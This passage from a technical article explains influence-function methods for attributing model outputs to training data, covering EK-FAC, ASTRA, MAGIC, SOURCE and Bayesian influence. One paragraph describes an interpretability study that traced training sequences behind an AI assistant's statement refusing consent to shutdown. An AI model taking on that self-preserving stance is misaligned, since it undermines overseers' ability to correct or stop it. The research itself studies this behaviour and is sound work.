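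Gₗ ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ggᵀ] = A ⊗ S

For the layer above, A and S together have two million entries, and the inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. The approximation A ⊗ S is exact if aaᵀ and ggᵀ are uncorrelated, as they are when activations and gradients are independent.

Suppose a layer has one weight, and that the activation a and the gradient g are both 1 on half the examples and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 0.5. The averages of a² and g² are also 0.5, and K-FAC multiplies them to get 0.25. Without damping, K-FAC therefore doubles the predicted movement of this weight, from 2 to 4. If the gradient were 1 exactly where the activation is 0, the true curvature would be 0 and K-FAC would still give 0.25, so the error can go in either direction. Such dependence between activations and gradients is plausible in real networks. Hong and colleagues mention parameters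 that rarely activate and also rarely receive large gradients.

EK-FAC corrects the size of the curvature. Write Q_A and Q_S for the eigenvectors of A and S. The eigenvectors of A ⊗ S are then Q = Q_A ⊗ Q_S, and its eigenvalues are products of the eigenvalues of A and S. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors but measures each eigenvalue directly, as the average squared gradient along its eigenvector:

Gₗ ≈ QΛQᵀ, with Λᵢᵢ = E[(Qᵀ∇)ᵢ²]

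Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the layer's weights. The example with one weight has only one direction, and the average squared gradient along it is 0.5, so EK-FAC is exact. Damping is easy to include because it adds λ to each entry of Λ.

If the eigenvectors are wrong, though, EK-FAC keeps them. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. On half the examples the inputs are (2, 1) and the gradient is 1, and on the other half the inputs are (2, −1) and the gradient is 0. The true block and its EK-FAC version are

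| | True block | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Second row | 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |

Over all the data, the average product of the two inputs is zero, so the eigenvectors of A lie along the individual weights. But only the examples with inputs (2, 1) produce any gradient, so the true eigenvectors point along (2, 1), with eigenvalue 2.5, and along (1, −2), with eigenvalue 0. EK-FAC gives a curvature of 0.8 along (1, −2) instead of 0. No other eigenvalues would fit the true block better with EK-FAC's eigenvectors. EK-FAC is exact only if the true eigenvectors have the product form Q_A ⊗ Q_S.

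### Influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They computed influence only through the MLP layers, which process each token separately, and treated the attention layers, embeddings and normalisation as fixed. The MLP layers hold most of the parameters, but the researchers acknowledge that the scores probably miss influence that passes through the rest of the network.

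A transformer needs a further approximation because the same weights act on every token, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens. If the T tokens in a sequence contribute independent terms, the block is T times the block for one token, and if they contribute identical terms, it is T² times as large. For real text the factor lies between these, and it probably differs by direction. Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if the tokens were independent, then fitted the eigenvalues with the full summed gradients. The scale along each eigenvector is therefore right on average, but the eigenvectors still depend on the independence assumption.

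"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" sets the damping for each layer to a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue. A direction with average curvature then keeps 91% of its undamped response, and one with a hundredth of the average keeps 9%. EK-FAC stores both sets of eigenvectors and all the eigenvalues, which takes 5.25 times the memory of the weights for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, the paper splits each of the matrices A and S into two diagonal blocks and treats the entries outside them as zero.

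To test the scores, Grosse and colleagues compared them with the PBRF, the modified version of retraining that keeps the model close to its current predictions and weights. They used MLPs trained on two regression datasets and on MNIST and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, and the 810-million-parameter language model. For each small model, they took 500 random training examples and calculated the Pearson correlation between the estimated effects on a test example's loss and the PBRF effects, then averaged the correlation over ten test examples. The language-model test followed the same design with five prompts and completions.

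Grosse and colleagues plot the correlations and use them to rank the methods. On every task, EK-FAC and LiSSA both beat a plain dot product between gradients, which is equivalent to replacing the curvature matrix with the identity. EK-FAC was competitive with LiSSA and much faster when there were several test items. This supports using EK-FAC in place of LiSSA, but LiSSA is a weak standard because it stopped after a fixed number of steps in these tests. The PBRF for the language model was also approximate. They computed it with many optimisation steps, and say they cannot be confident of solving the problem accurately for large models.

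They also compared the rankings by eye, using the 810-million-parameter model to score 100,000 training sequences for the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index". Of the 50 sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest, 36 contained at least one of the keywords "consumer price index", "measure" and "inflation", compared with 10 for the gradient dot product. Including the curvature clearly changes the ranking, and improves it if the aim is to find relevant sequences. But a sequence can share words with a prompt without having affected the model's answer.

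At larger scales, the main results concern what the top sequences have in common. When the test item was an AI assistant's statement that it did not consent to being shut down, the top 20 sequences for the 810-million-parameter model shared short phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were at best vaguely related in meaning. The top sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was a science fiction passage in which a crew prepares to leave behind a ship's computer named Hal. Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more abstractly. Before choosing which sequences to show, they set aside those whose influence came from only a few tokens. These sequences often looked irrelevant, but the researchers say it is not yet clear whether they reflect errors in the algorithm or real influence.

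Another conclusion depends on the absolute size of the scores. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. None of the eight test items in that analysis had a training sequence with a score above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Grosse and colleagues infer that the model learned these completions from many sequences together. They may well be right, but their test against the PBRF does not check the absolute size of the scores, because it uses a Pearson correlation, which, like the LDS, is unaffected by their overall scale.

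### Which replacement costs the most accuracy

The PBRF also cannot be used to measure the error from replacing the Hessian with the GGN, because its curvature at the trained weights is the GGN. Measuring that error requires retraining and an exact Hessian, and both are possible only for very small networks.

Hong and colleagues ran this experiment on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They trained MLPs with tanh activations, which are smooth, so that the term missing from the GGN would also appear within layers. They varied the length of training (10, 100 or 1,000 epochs), the depth (1, 4 or 8 layers) and the width. For each setting they drew 100 random halves of the training data and retrained on each with 50 seeds, about 5,000 runs in all. They then computed the LDS of influence estimates made with each of the five matrices.

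The error of a matrix was measured by multiplying a training gradient v by the matrix's inverse and then by the exact Hessian. If the matrix equaled the exact Hessian, the result would be v, so the error is the squared distance between the result and v, divided by the squared length of v and averaged over training gradients.

They report the same order of accuracy across their settings: the Hessian matched or slightly outperformed the GGN, followed by the block-diagonal GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC. Matrices with lower error generally had a higher LDS. The assumptions behind influence functions fail in neural networks, so a more faithful Hessian might have made no difference. The gaps between the methods narrowed towards the end of training and widened with depth.

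The next table divides the difference between the Hessian and K-FAC into its four parts, for networks with eight layers of 16 units. Each cell gives one part's share of the total increase in curvature error, then its share of the total loss of LDS.

| Replacement | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian → GGN | 3.5%, 71.6% | 2.6%, 19.4% | 0.0%, 5.2% |
| GGN → block-diagonal GGN | 6.7%, 13.1% | 12.6%, 26.3% | 8.3%, 47.0% |
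| Block-diagonal GGN → EK-FAC | 29.6%, −2.3% | 26.8%, 30.4% | 50.7%, 8.7% |
| EK-FAC → K-FAC | 60.2%, 17.6% | 58.1%, 24.0% | 41.0%, 39.2% |

At 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN adds almost nothing to the curvature error but coincides with most of the drop in LDS. Most of the curvature error comes from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which coincide with less than a fifth of the drop. A matrix can therefore be close to the Hessian by this measure and still lose information that matters for predicting the results of retraining. By 1,000 epochs, the network's predictions are nearly right, so the term that the GGN omits is small and using the GGN lowers LDS only slightly.

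The paper's text describes the 71.6% as a drop in percentage points, but the entries for each setting add up to 100, so they are shares of a total. A 47% share at 1,000 epochs may be small in absolute terms, because the methods were close together by then. The −2.3% is a slight gain, an exception to the reported ordering.

The signs also differ between the paper's tables. The tables for training length and depth show losses of LDS as negative numbers that add up to −100, while the entries in the width table are all positive and add up to +100. Taken literally, the width table would mean that every cruder matrix improved the LDS, but the text reports the usual order of methods for width as well. The width table most likely gives each loss as a positive share of the total loss.

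According to the abstract, the eigenvalues of K-FAC account for most of both the error and the "influence loss". In the tables, they account for most of the error in five of the eight settings, but for less than half of the LDS loss in every setting (17.6% to 45.6%). In networks with one layer of 32 or 128 units, ignoring the links between layers accounted for the largest share of the LDS loss, at 47.3% and 42.8%. So correcting the eigenvalues helps, but no single repair would recover most of the lost accuracy in every setting.

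Hong and colleagues did not use damping, because they thought it would make the comparison between matrices unfair. They used a pseudo-inverse, which inverts every eigenvalue larger than 0.0001 in absolute value and replaces the others with 0. An eigenvalue of 0.00011 therefore becomes about 9,100, while an eigenvalue of 0.00009 becomes 0. Adding damping of 0.001 to each before inverting would give about 900 and 920. A small error in an eigenvalue near the threshold can therefore have a much larger effect than it would with damping. Hong and colleagues did not test other thresholds, so the shares in the table might be different with the damping that Grosse and colleagues used.

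The experiment also used only one small dataset and no convolutional networks or transformers, and Hong and colleagues note that the uncertainty was not negligible early in training and in deep networks. They warn that the ranking of methods may not hold for larger models. The result at 10 epochs may still matter for language models, because they never predict every next token with certainty, so the errors eᵢₖ in the missing term do not all go to zero. These errors could largely cancel, though, if the model's probabilities were accurate in each context. Nobody has shown how large the term is for a model with billions of parameters, or whether including it would improve the scores.

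### Using EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solution

The errors from splitting G into layers and factoring each layer are avoidable, at a price. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, use EK-FAC only to choose the steps of an iterative solver. Their method, ASTRA, repeats

tₖ₊₁ = tₖ + α(P + λI)⁻¹[v − (G + λI)tₖ]

where v is the gradient of the test item, P is the EK-FAC matrix and α is a step size. The product of G with tₖ comes from a random batch of data and does not require storing G. With α = 1 and a start at zero, the first step gives the ordinary EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct it, and on average they stop moving only when the bracket is zero, which happens at tₖ = (G + λI)⁻¹v. An error in P therefore changes how fast the solver converges but not the answer it approaches.

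For example, suppose the damped curvature along one direction is 0.5, EK-FAC estimates it as 0.8, and v is 1. The correct answer is 2. With α = 1, ASTRA's successive answers are 1.25, 1.72, 1.89 and 1.96. EK-FAC alone would stay at 1.25 however much data was used to fit it, because it computes a different quantity from the damped GGN formula. ASTRA computes the same quantity as the formula, with only an error that more computation reduces.

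Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA by retraining models on random halves of the data. They used MLPs on MNIST, FashionMNIST and two regression datasets, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost all settings. Its LDS reached about 0.5 in many of them, and often 0.6 when the researchers averaged influence scores across models trained with different seeds. Training noise in the benchmark may explain part of the remaining gap from 1.

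The gain was largest for the ResNet-9, where averaged ASTRA scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at many positions in an image, and EK-FAC requires extra assumptions for these layers, including that gradients at different positions are uncorrelated. Much of the ResNet-9's shortfall came from how EK-FAC approximated the inverse, which makes it harder to attribute poor influence scores to the influence formula alone.

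ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a step size of 0.01 worked in all four settings for which Wang and colleagues plot its convergence. The accuracy of the plain iterative solver, which is essentially LiSSA, was very sensitive to the step size, and the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1 across those settings. Wang and colleagues also calculate that stopping the plain solver early, after J steps with step size α, adds damping of roughly 1/(αJ), or 0.01 with α = 0.1 and 1,000 steps.

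Keeping the flat directions, which this extra damping suppresses most, improved the LDS. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Wang and colleagues kept only the part of the solution along eigenvectors with EK-FAC eigenvalues above a cut-off, which they lowered from 0.1 to 0.00001. The LDS was much lower when they kept only the steepest directions. As the solver ran for longer, the LDS continued to rise after the steep directions had converged. They used light damping of 0.0001 to make the effect visible, so keeping the flat directions may help less under heavier damping. Even so, the result suggests that methods that save memory by projecting gradients onto a few steep directions may lose accuracy.

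The finding need not conflict with Grosse and colleagues' report that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, because a truncated and poorly tuned LiSSA can be just as far from the exact product as EK-FAC. ASTRA still makes the first replacement, using the GGN instead of the Hessian, so its scores omit whatever the Hessian's missing term would have contributed.

### An error bound with the correct eigenvectors built in

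Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive a bound that would make such corrections look unnecessary. They write the true matrix as QΛ_trueQᵀ and its EK-FAC approximation as QΛ_EKQᵀ, and obtain

‖error‖ ≤ ‖(Λ_true + λI)⁻¹ − (Λ_EK + λI)⁻¹‖ · ‖v‖

The conclusion that the error depends only on how well EK-FAC's eigenvalues match the true ones follows from correct algebra, but the derivation assumes that both matrices have the same eigenvectors Q. It therefore leaves out the error from wrong eigenvectors, which EK-FAC cannot repair.

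EK-FAC sets each eigenvalue to the average squared gradient along its eigenvector. If the eigenvectors are those of the true matrix, as the bound assumes, that average is the true eigenvalue, so the right-hand side is zero apart from the sampling error in estimating the averages. The bound therefore does not limit how far EK-FAC can be from G in a real network.

Without the assumption, the bound can fail. In the earlier layer with two inputs, the true eigenvalues are 2.5 and 0, and EK-FAC's are 2 and 0.5. With damping of 0.1 and a push of strength 1 along (1, −2), the bound on the error is 8.33, but the actual error is 8.58. The excess is small here, but it shows that the eigenvalues alone do not determine the error.

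Zhu and Cangelosi also claim that EK-FAC has a significantly smaller error than LiSSA for large models because it requires no iterative refinement, but their analysis does not support this. The error they derive for LiSSA shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows, apart from noise from random batches, while EK-FAC's error stays the same after fitting. EK-FAC may well be more accurate for a given amount of computation, but this would need to be tested experimentally. Their experiments include one LDS value for each of four image datasets, ranging from 0.43 to 0.50, with no comparison between the two methods.

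### Comparisons at large scale

Grosse and colleagues compared EK-FAC scores with the PBRF on models of up to 810 million parameters. On the largest of these, they also tested the extra split of A and S into blocks, which slightly lowered the correlation with the full EK-FAC scores. At 52 billion parameters, they tested compressing the test gradients, which allows one pass through the training data to serve many test items. Scores from compressed and uncompressed gradients agreed closely, but both used the same EK-FAC matrix, so their agreement is not evidence about the accuracy of that matrix.

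Comparisons with retraining have used only smaller models. Wang and colleagues needed 1,000 fine-tuned GPT-2 models to compute the LDS, and fine-tuning on a small collection of text takes much less compute than pretraining. The controlled retraining by Sindlinger and colleagues also used GPT-2-type models. For the 52-billion-parameter model, agreement with the PBRF is therefore extrapolated from a model about one sixty-fourth of its size, and agreement with retraining is extrapolated from even smaller models.

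Researchers could close part of this gap without retraining anything. Running a few hundred ASTRA steps for each of a handful of test items would bring the scores close to those from the damped GGN. Comparing them with the EK-FAC scores would then measure the combined error from separating the layers and factoring their curvature. Each test item would require a few hundred batches of gradient computations, which is little compared with scanning at least 10 million training sequences, as Grosse and colleagues did for most of their results.

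## Influence functions when training is random

Even with the exact curvature, influence functions would be hard to check against leave-one-out retraining, because the random choices in each training run can have a larger effect than removing one example.

Suppose that removing one example shifts the average output by σ/50, where σ is the standard deviation between runs on the same data. With N runs on the full dataset and N runs without the example, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/N). The shift equals two standard errors when √(2/N) = 1/100, which requires N = 20,000, or 40,000 runs in total. Even then, the measured difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time.

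Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that such noise explains why attribution methods seem to fail at predicting the effect of removing a single example. They trained a small network on UCI Concrete, a dataset of about a thousand concrete mixtures and their strengths, and retrained it many times, leaving out one example at a time. The predictions barely correlated with the outputs of single retrained models, but the correlation between average predictions and average outputs approached 0.9 with hundreds of seeds. A flawless method could produce the same pattern. If the noise variance were 70 times the variance of the true effects, its correlation would be 0.12 with single runs and 0.90 with averages over 300 runs, according to the formula given earlier for the LDS.

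The predictions in this experiment came from unrolled differentiation, which takes more computation than influence functions. The result therefore shows that leave-one-out retraining contains a signal, but not that influence functions recover it.

### Influence on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose a different target. In *distributional training data attribution*, the user wants to know how removing an example changes the whole distribution of trained models. Let X be the output of a model trained on all the data with a random seed, and Y the output of a model trained without z. Then

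distributional influence of z = Δ(distribution of X, distribution of Y)

where Δ is some measure of how two distributions differ. *Mean influence* is E[X] − E[Y], the leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds. *Variance influence* is Var(Y) − Var(X). *Wasserstein influence* also picks up differences in shape. If the output is a single number, one can calculate it by sorting both sets of outputs, pairing them by rank and taking the root mean square of the differences.

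Suppose three runs on the full data give outputs of 4, 5 and 6:

| Example removed | Outputs | Mean influence | Variance influence | Wasserstein influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 5, 8 | 0 | 5.3 | 1.6 |

Ranking by mean influence would miss B, even though removing B makes the model much less predictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a synthetic regression task. The removal with the largest Wasserstein influence mainly increased the spread, while a different removal moved the mean most.

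They also ranked random subsets of real training data by the effect of leaving them out. The top tenth by mean influence and the top tenth by Wasserstein influence overlapped by 47% on UCI Concrete and 54% on MNIST. For mean and variance influence, the overlap was 8% and 11%, close to the 10% expected from two unrelated rankings. Some of that disagreement may be noise. Their LDS experiments used 50 seeds per subset, and a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%.

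The LDS tests only mean influence, so a method can score well on it without predicting other changes. In these experiments, only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well. EK-FAC influence scores were so badly scaled that Mlodozeniec and colleagues had to multiply them by a correction factor before the predicted distributions looked reasonable. The LDS would not have detected this problem. Influence functions had one success with variance, on MNIST, where they identified training images whose removal reduced it, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

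### Differentiating through training

*Unrolled differentiation* follows the effect of an example through every training step. Suppose that each step multiplies the gradient of z by 1 − s, so that s = 0 is ordinary training and s = 1 removes z. Write r for the derivative of the parameters with respect to s, taken at s = 0. The initial parameters do not depend on s, so r starts at zero. With step size η and batches of B examples, each training step updates it by

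rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + (η/B)∇L(z, θₜ)

where Hₜ is the average Hessian over the batch, and the last term appears only if z is in that batch. After T steps, the predicted parameters without z are θ_T + r_T.

For example, suppose η is 0.1, the batch size is 10 and z has a gradient of 1 in some direction. The step that uses z adds 0.01 to r in that direction. If the curvature there is 0.5, each later step multiplies this contribution by 0.95, and only 0.00006 remains after 100 steps. If the curvature is 0.0001, almost all of the 0.01 remains.

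Mlodozeniec and colleagues get a distribution by training several models on all the data and shifting each one by its own r_T. The shifted models approximate models trained without z. The recursion needs no stored history, but it carries a vector with as many entries as the network has parameters for every example or group the analyst might remove. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the largest network anyone had unrolled exactly by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

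### Two theorems about influence functions

Influence functions need only the final parameters, so it would be useful to know when they agree with unrolling. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that they do after a long enough run, apart from a component in the flat directions, if:

- the gradients and second derivatives are bounded and change smoothly with the parameters;
- every batch is an independent random draw from the same dataset;
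- the step sizes shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, as with 1/t;
- the parameters and r stay bounded, and the parameters converge to a local minimum;
- at that minimum, the gradient of z has no component in the flat directions, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian are not arbitrarily small;
- near the minimum, gradient descent with very small steps converges quickly.

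Under these assumptions r_T approaches

(1/n) H⁺∇L(z, θ*) + a component in the flat directions

where θ* is the minimum and H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the Hessian, which leaves zero eigenvalues at zero. The flat component depends on the path of the run and may never settle. If the parameters approach a saddle point instead of a minimum, Mlodozeniec and colleagues expect r to diverge.

These conditions are much weaker than strong convexity, because they allow the loss to have many minima, including flat valleys. But the theorem concerns the derivative at s = 0, and removing an example means setting s = 1, so extrapolating from one to the other is as uncertain as before.

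Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on UCI Concrete by comparing the two sets of predictions with each other, not with the results of retraining. The correlation reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller steps. The gradient of the model's output had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the part that influence functions omit hardly affected the predictions. The networks they describe for this dataset have about 4,800 and 34,000 parameters, far too few to show that the same holds for a language model.

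The other theorem treats the trained parameters as a random draw from a *Boltzmann distribution*, in which the probability of θ is proportional to

exp(−β(R(θ) − εL(z, θ)))

Here R is the average training loss, ε is the reduction in the weight of z, and the *inverse temperature* β sets how strongly the distribution favors low loss. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a noisy variant of ordinary training, converges to this distribution. As β grows, the probability concentrates at the global minima.

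A *transport map* shifts each draw from the original distribution so that the shifted draws approximate the distribution with z down-weighted. In the limit of large β and for small ε, no other smooth, bounded shift proportional to ε gives a closer match than the influence function. Mlodozeniec and colleagues measure the match by the Kullback-Leibler divergence divided by β; the divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. With one parameter, a quadratic loss of curvature h and a constant gradient g for z, the distribution is a bell curve. Down-weighting z moves the curve's centre by εg/h without changing its width, which is exactly the shift the influence function gives.

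The proof assumes that z has the same loss at every global minimum. Without this condition, influence functions can miss most of the change. Suppose that two equally wide minima fit the training data equally well, but the loss on z is higher by 1 at one of them. Down-weighting z makes that minimum exp(βε) times as probable as the other, or about 22,000 times when βε is 10. Nearly all the probability is then at that minimum, but the influence function only predicts a small shift of each draw within its own minimum.

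### Predicting one run exactly

An analyst can also hold the randomness fixed instead of averaging over it. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits an attribution method's expected squared error into the distance between its prediction and the model's average output over seeds, and the variance of that output. No attribution method can reduce the variance, because it does not come from the data. If the initial weights and the batch order are fixed, the variance is zero and a perfect prediction becomes possible.

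This changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose that removing z changes the output by 3, −1 and 1 in three runs with different seeds. MAGIC applied to the first run estimates the 3, while the mean over the three runs is 1. If the model from the first run is deployed, someone who wants to know why it gave a certain answer may well need the 3, whereas someone choosing data for the next model needs the mean.

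MAGIC computes the *metagradient*, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines as a gradient taken through the entire training procedure. It starts from the gradient of the measured output with respect to the final parameters and works backwards through the recorded run, adding up each training example's contributions across the steps. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one output, whereas the recursion above gives the influence of one example on every output.

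Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained with the same seed. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in absolute size. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, up to 20%, because a straight-line extrapolation gets worse with distance.

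These figures are not comparable with the LDS values in earlier sections, which come from averages over several seeds and usually from removing half the data. The comparison with older methods is also a little unfair, because those methods were mostly designed to predict average behaviour and here were tested on predicting a single run.

MAGIC requires training to be *smooth*, meaning that a small change in the data weights causes only a small change in the metagradient. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so the user has to modify them. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data in those steps. Each test item also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so MAGIC is faster than EK-FAC for one CIFAR-10 test image but much slower for thousands.

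Long runs can also cause numerical problems. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the quantity MAGIC carries backwards from step to step overflows over a full run. For example, if this quantity grows by 1% at each step, 10,000 steps multiply it by about 10⁴³, more than a standard 32-bit number can hold.

### Averaging over the order of the data

SOURCE, the method introduced in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, has a target between these two. It fixes the initial weights and averages over the order of the batches. It also avoids most of the computation in exact unrolling by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each one. For a segment of K steps, a direction with curvature h then responds to a gradient of 1 by

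(1 − exp(−ηKh))/h

up to the factor of 1/n. This is close to 1/(h + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), the damped influence function. With η = 0.1 and K = 1,000, λ is 0.01:

| Curvature h | SOURCE, one segment | Damped influence function | Undamped influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 99 | 10,000 |

Gradient descent barely moves along a flat direction in 1,000 steps, but the undamped formula predicts a shift that would take longer to occur. If the target is the effect on a run of this length, damping of about 0.01 brings the estimate closer to it, so damping need not be an arbitrary repair.

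When training is divided into several segments, SOURCE also accounts for how later training changes an earlier effect. Each later segment multiplies the effect by exp(−ηKh). If ηK is 10 in that segment, 37% of the effect survives where the curvature h is 0.1, but only 0.005% where it is 1. Ordinary influence functions cannot account for this, because they do not depend on when an example appeared in training.

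The tests of SOURCE used networks with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters, and in most cases six checkpoints and three segments. When the scores came from a single trained model, SOURCE had a higher LDS than influence functions computed with EK-FAC on every task. The differences were clearest where training had not converged. After only three epochs on data with some corrupted labels, SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that adds up products of gradients from saved checkpoints. SOURCE also did well at tracing a model's behaviour to data from an earlier training stage. When single examples were removed, however, the correlations dropped sharply for all the methods, as expected from the signal-to-noise arithmetic.

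SOURCE still uses EK-FAC for the Hessian, so it has the curvature errors described in the previous section. Wang and colleagues applied their iterative correction to SOURCE as well. They also found that averaging scores over models with different seeds helped much more after the correction. A plausible reason is that averaging cancels errors that vary with the seed but not a bias that every model shares.

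### Replacing the inverse Hessian with a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid inverting the Hessian by sampling parameters around the trained model. They draw from a distribution proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

where θ* is now the trained model and γ is the *localisation strength*, which keeps the samples near it. Let φ be the output of interest. Differentiating its average with respect to the weight of z gives

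Bayesian influence of z on φ = −Cov(L(z, θ), φ(θ))

The sign is negative because the formula describes giving z more weight. Removing z has the opposite effect.

The covariance can replace the inverse Hessian because samples spread out more where the loss is flatter. Suppose the total loss has curvature h along one direction, and L(z, θ) and φ are linear with slopes a and b. The samples have variance 1/(h + γ), so the covariance is ab/(h + γ), which is the influence function with damping γ. If the loss is not quadratic, the covariance also includes higher-order effects that the influence function leaves out.

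Kreer and colleagues draw the samples with SGLD and record the losses on the training and test examples at each draw. This works for any differentiable network, including the attention layers that EK-FAC usually omits. They applied it to the language model Pythia-2.8B and found that it linked words to their translations and numbers to their spellings. They also report that it predicted the results of retraining about as well as the best influence-function approximations, and often better.

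Each sample here is a perturbed copy of one trained model, so the samples do not represent the distribution over training runs, and a model trained from another seed could lie far from all of them. More samples reduce the error in the covariance, but the result still depends on γ and the inverse temperature, and Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a rigorous way to choose either. They also warn that SGLD may not sample the intended distribution accurately in a neural network, which would add a systematic error.

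### Compatibility with the PBRF

Mlodozeniec and colleagues present their theorems as a return to the original goal of predicting retraining, which the PBRF replaces with a response that stays close to the current model. The two accounts are mathematically compatible. The derivative of the PBRF and the long-run limit of unrolling give nearly the same scores if the model has converged and its predictions are nearly perfect, so that G is close to H, and if λ is small compared with the nonzero eigenvalues. Under these conditions, the same score can estimate both the effect of retraining and the PBRF's response.

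They differ over the evidence. Training noise could have produced the near-zero correlations that Bae and colleagues found with cold-start retraining, even if influence functions predicted the average effect perfectly. Using the same seed for both runs would not have removed the noise unless training was smooth. But averaging over seeds would not remove every gap that Bae and colleagues measured, because a model that stopped training early is still far from a minimum whatever the seed.

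One could test this by retraining the same networks with hundreds of seeds for each deletion and comparing the averages with both the influence estimates and the PBRF. The UCI Concrete experiment comes closest to this test, but it used unrolled differentiation and a small regression network.

SOURCE also suggests a way to reconcile the two accounts of damping. In the PBRF the analyst chooses λ, whereas in SOURCE it follows from the run's length K and step size η. An analyst who wants to estimate the effect of retraining therefore has a reason to prefer a λ near 1/(ηK), even if a larger value would agree better with the PBRF.

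### Language models trained for one pass

Suppose that a language model sees each training sequence once and that the learning rate is still high when training stops. Several assumptions of the convergence theorem then fail:

- *Shrinking steps.* The parameters keep moving until the last step, so neither they nor r settle.
- *Convergence to a minimum.* The loss may still be falling, and the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues. Along those directions, r grows at every step.
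- *Independent batches.* A sequence that appears once cannot appear in later batches, so its effect on a particular run depends on its position.

The failure of independence may matter least for average effects. If the curvature and the gradient of z stayed constant, averaging over all positions in a single pass would give almost exactly SOURCE's formula with one segment. In any one run, though, a sequence's position can matter a great deal. With η = 0.1 and a curvature of 0.1, a sequence seen 1,000 steps before the end keeps about 0.004% of its initial effect, and one seen 10 steps before the end keeps about 90%.

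The Boltzmann theorem does not fit this case either. It holds in the limit of zero temperature, but a high learning rate adds noise, which corresponds to a high temperature. A single pass may also be too short for the parameters to reach any stable distribution.

The PBRF is still well defined here because it does not require convergence, but it does not predict the result of retraining. SOURCE is better suited to that, if a few segments can capture how the gradients and curvature change during the run.

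## Fisher information in optimisation and continual learning

For influence functions, any approximation to the curvature may reduce accuracy. Martens and Grosse designed K-FAC, an approximation to the Fisher information matrix, to train networks faster, and for that purpose it can work better than the exact matrix. Researchers also use the Fisher information to decide which weights a network should preserve while it learns a new task.

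### Fisher information and the natural gradient

Suppose a network with parameters θ gives label y the probability p(y | x, θ) for input x, and let g be the gradient of log p(y | x, θ) with respect to θ. The *Fisher information matrix* is

F = E[ggᵀ]

The average is over inputs from the data and, for each input, over labels drawn from the network's own predictions rather than the true labels. For a small parameter change δ, ½δᵀFδ approximates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions.

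Suppose a model of a coin has one parameter θ and predicts heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Its Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Raising θ by 0.1 moves a prediction of 0.5 to 0.525, but moves a prediction of 0.99 only to 0.991.

Ordinary gradient descent steps in the direction that reduces the loss fastest per unit of distance between parameter settings. In 1998 Shun-ichi Amari proposed measuring the distance between the model's predictions instead, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The resulting step is proportional to the *natural gradient*, F⁻¹∇L, where F is the Fisher information matrix and L is the loss. For small steps, its effect on the model does not depend on how the parameters are expressed. Replacing θ with φ = 10θ makes an ordinary gradient step change the model only a hundredth as much, but does not alter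 the effect of a natural gradient step. This invariance still motivates new methods, such as the one in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026).

Since F equals the GGN for the usual losses, natural gradient descent is also an approximate second-order method. According to the University of Toronto course notes *Second-Order Optimization* (2021), exact second-order updates are impractical for all but the smallest networks. K-FAC therefore replaces each layer's block of F with A ⊗ S, built from the layer's activations and gradients.

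### K-FAC compared with exact updates

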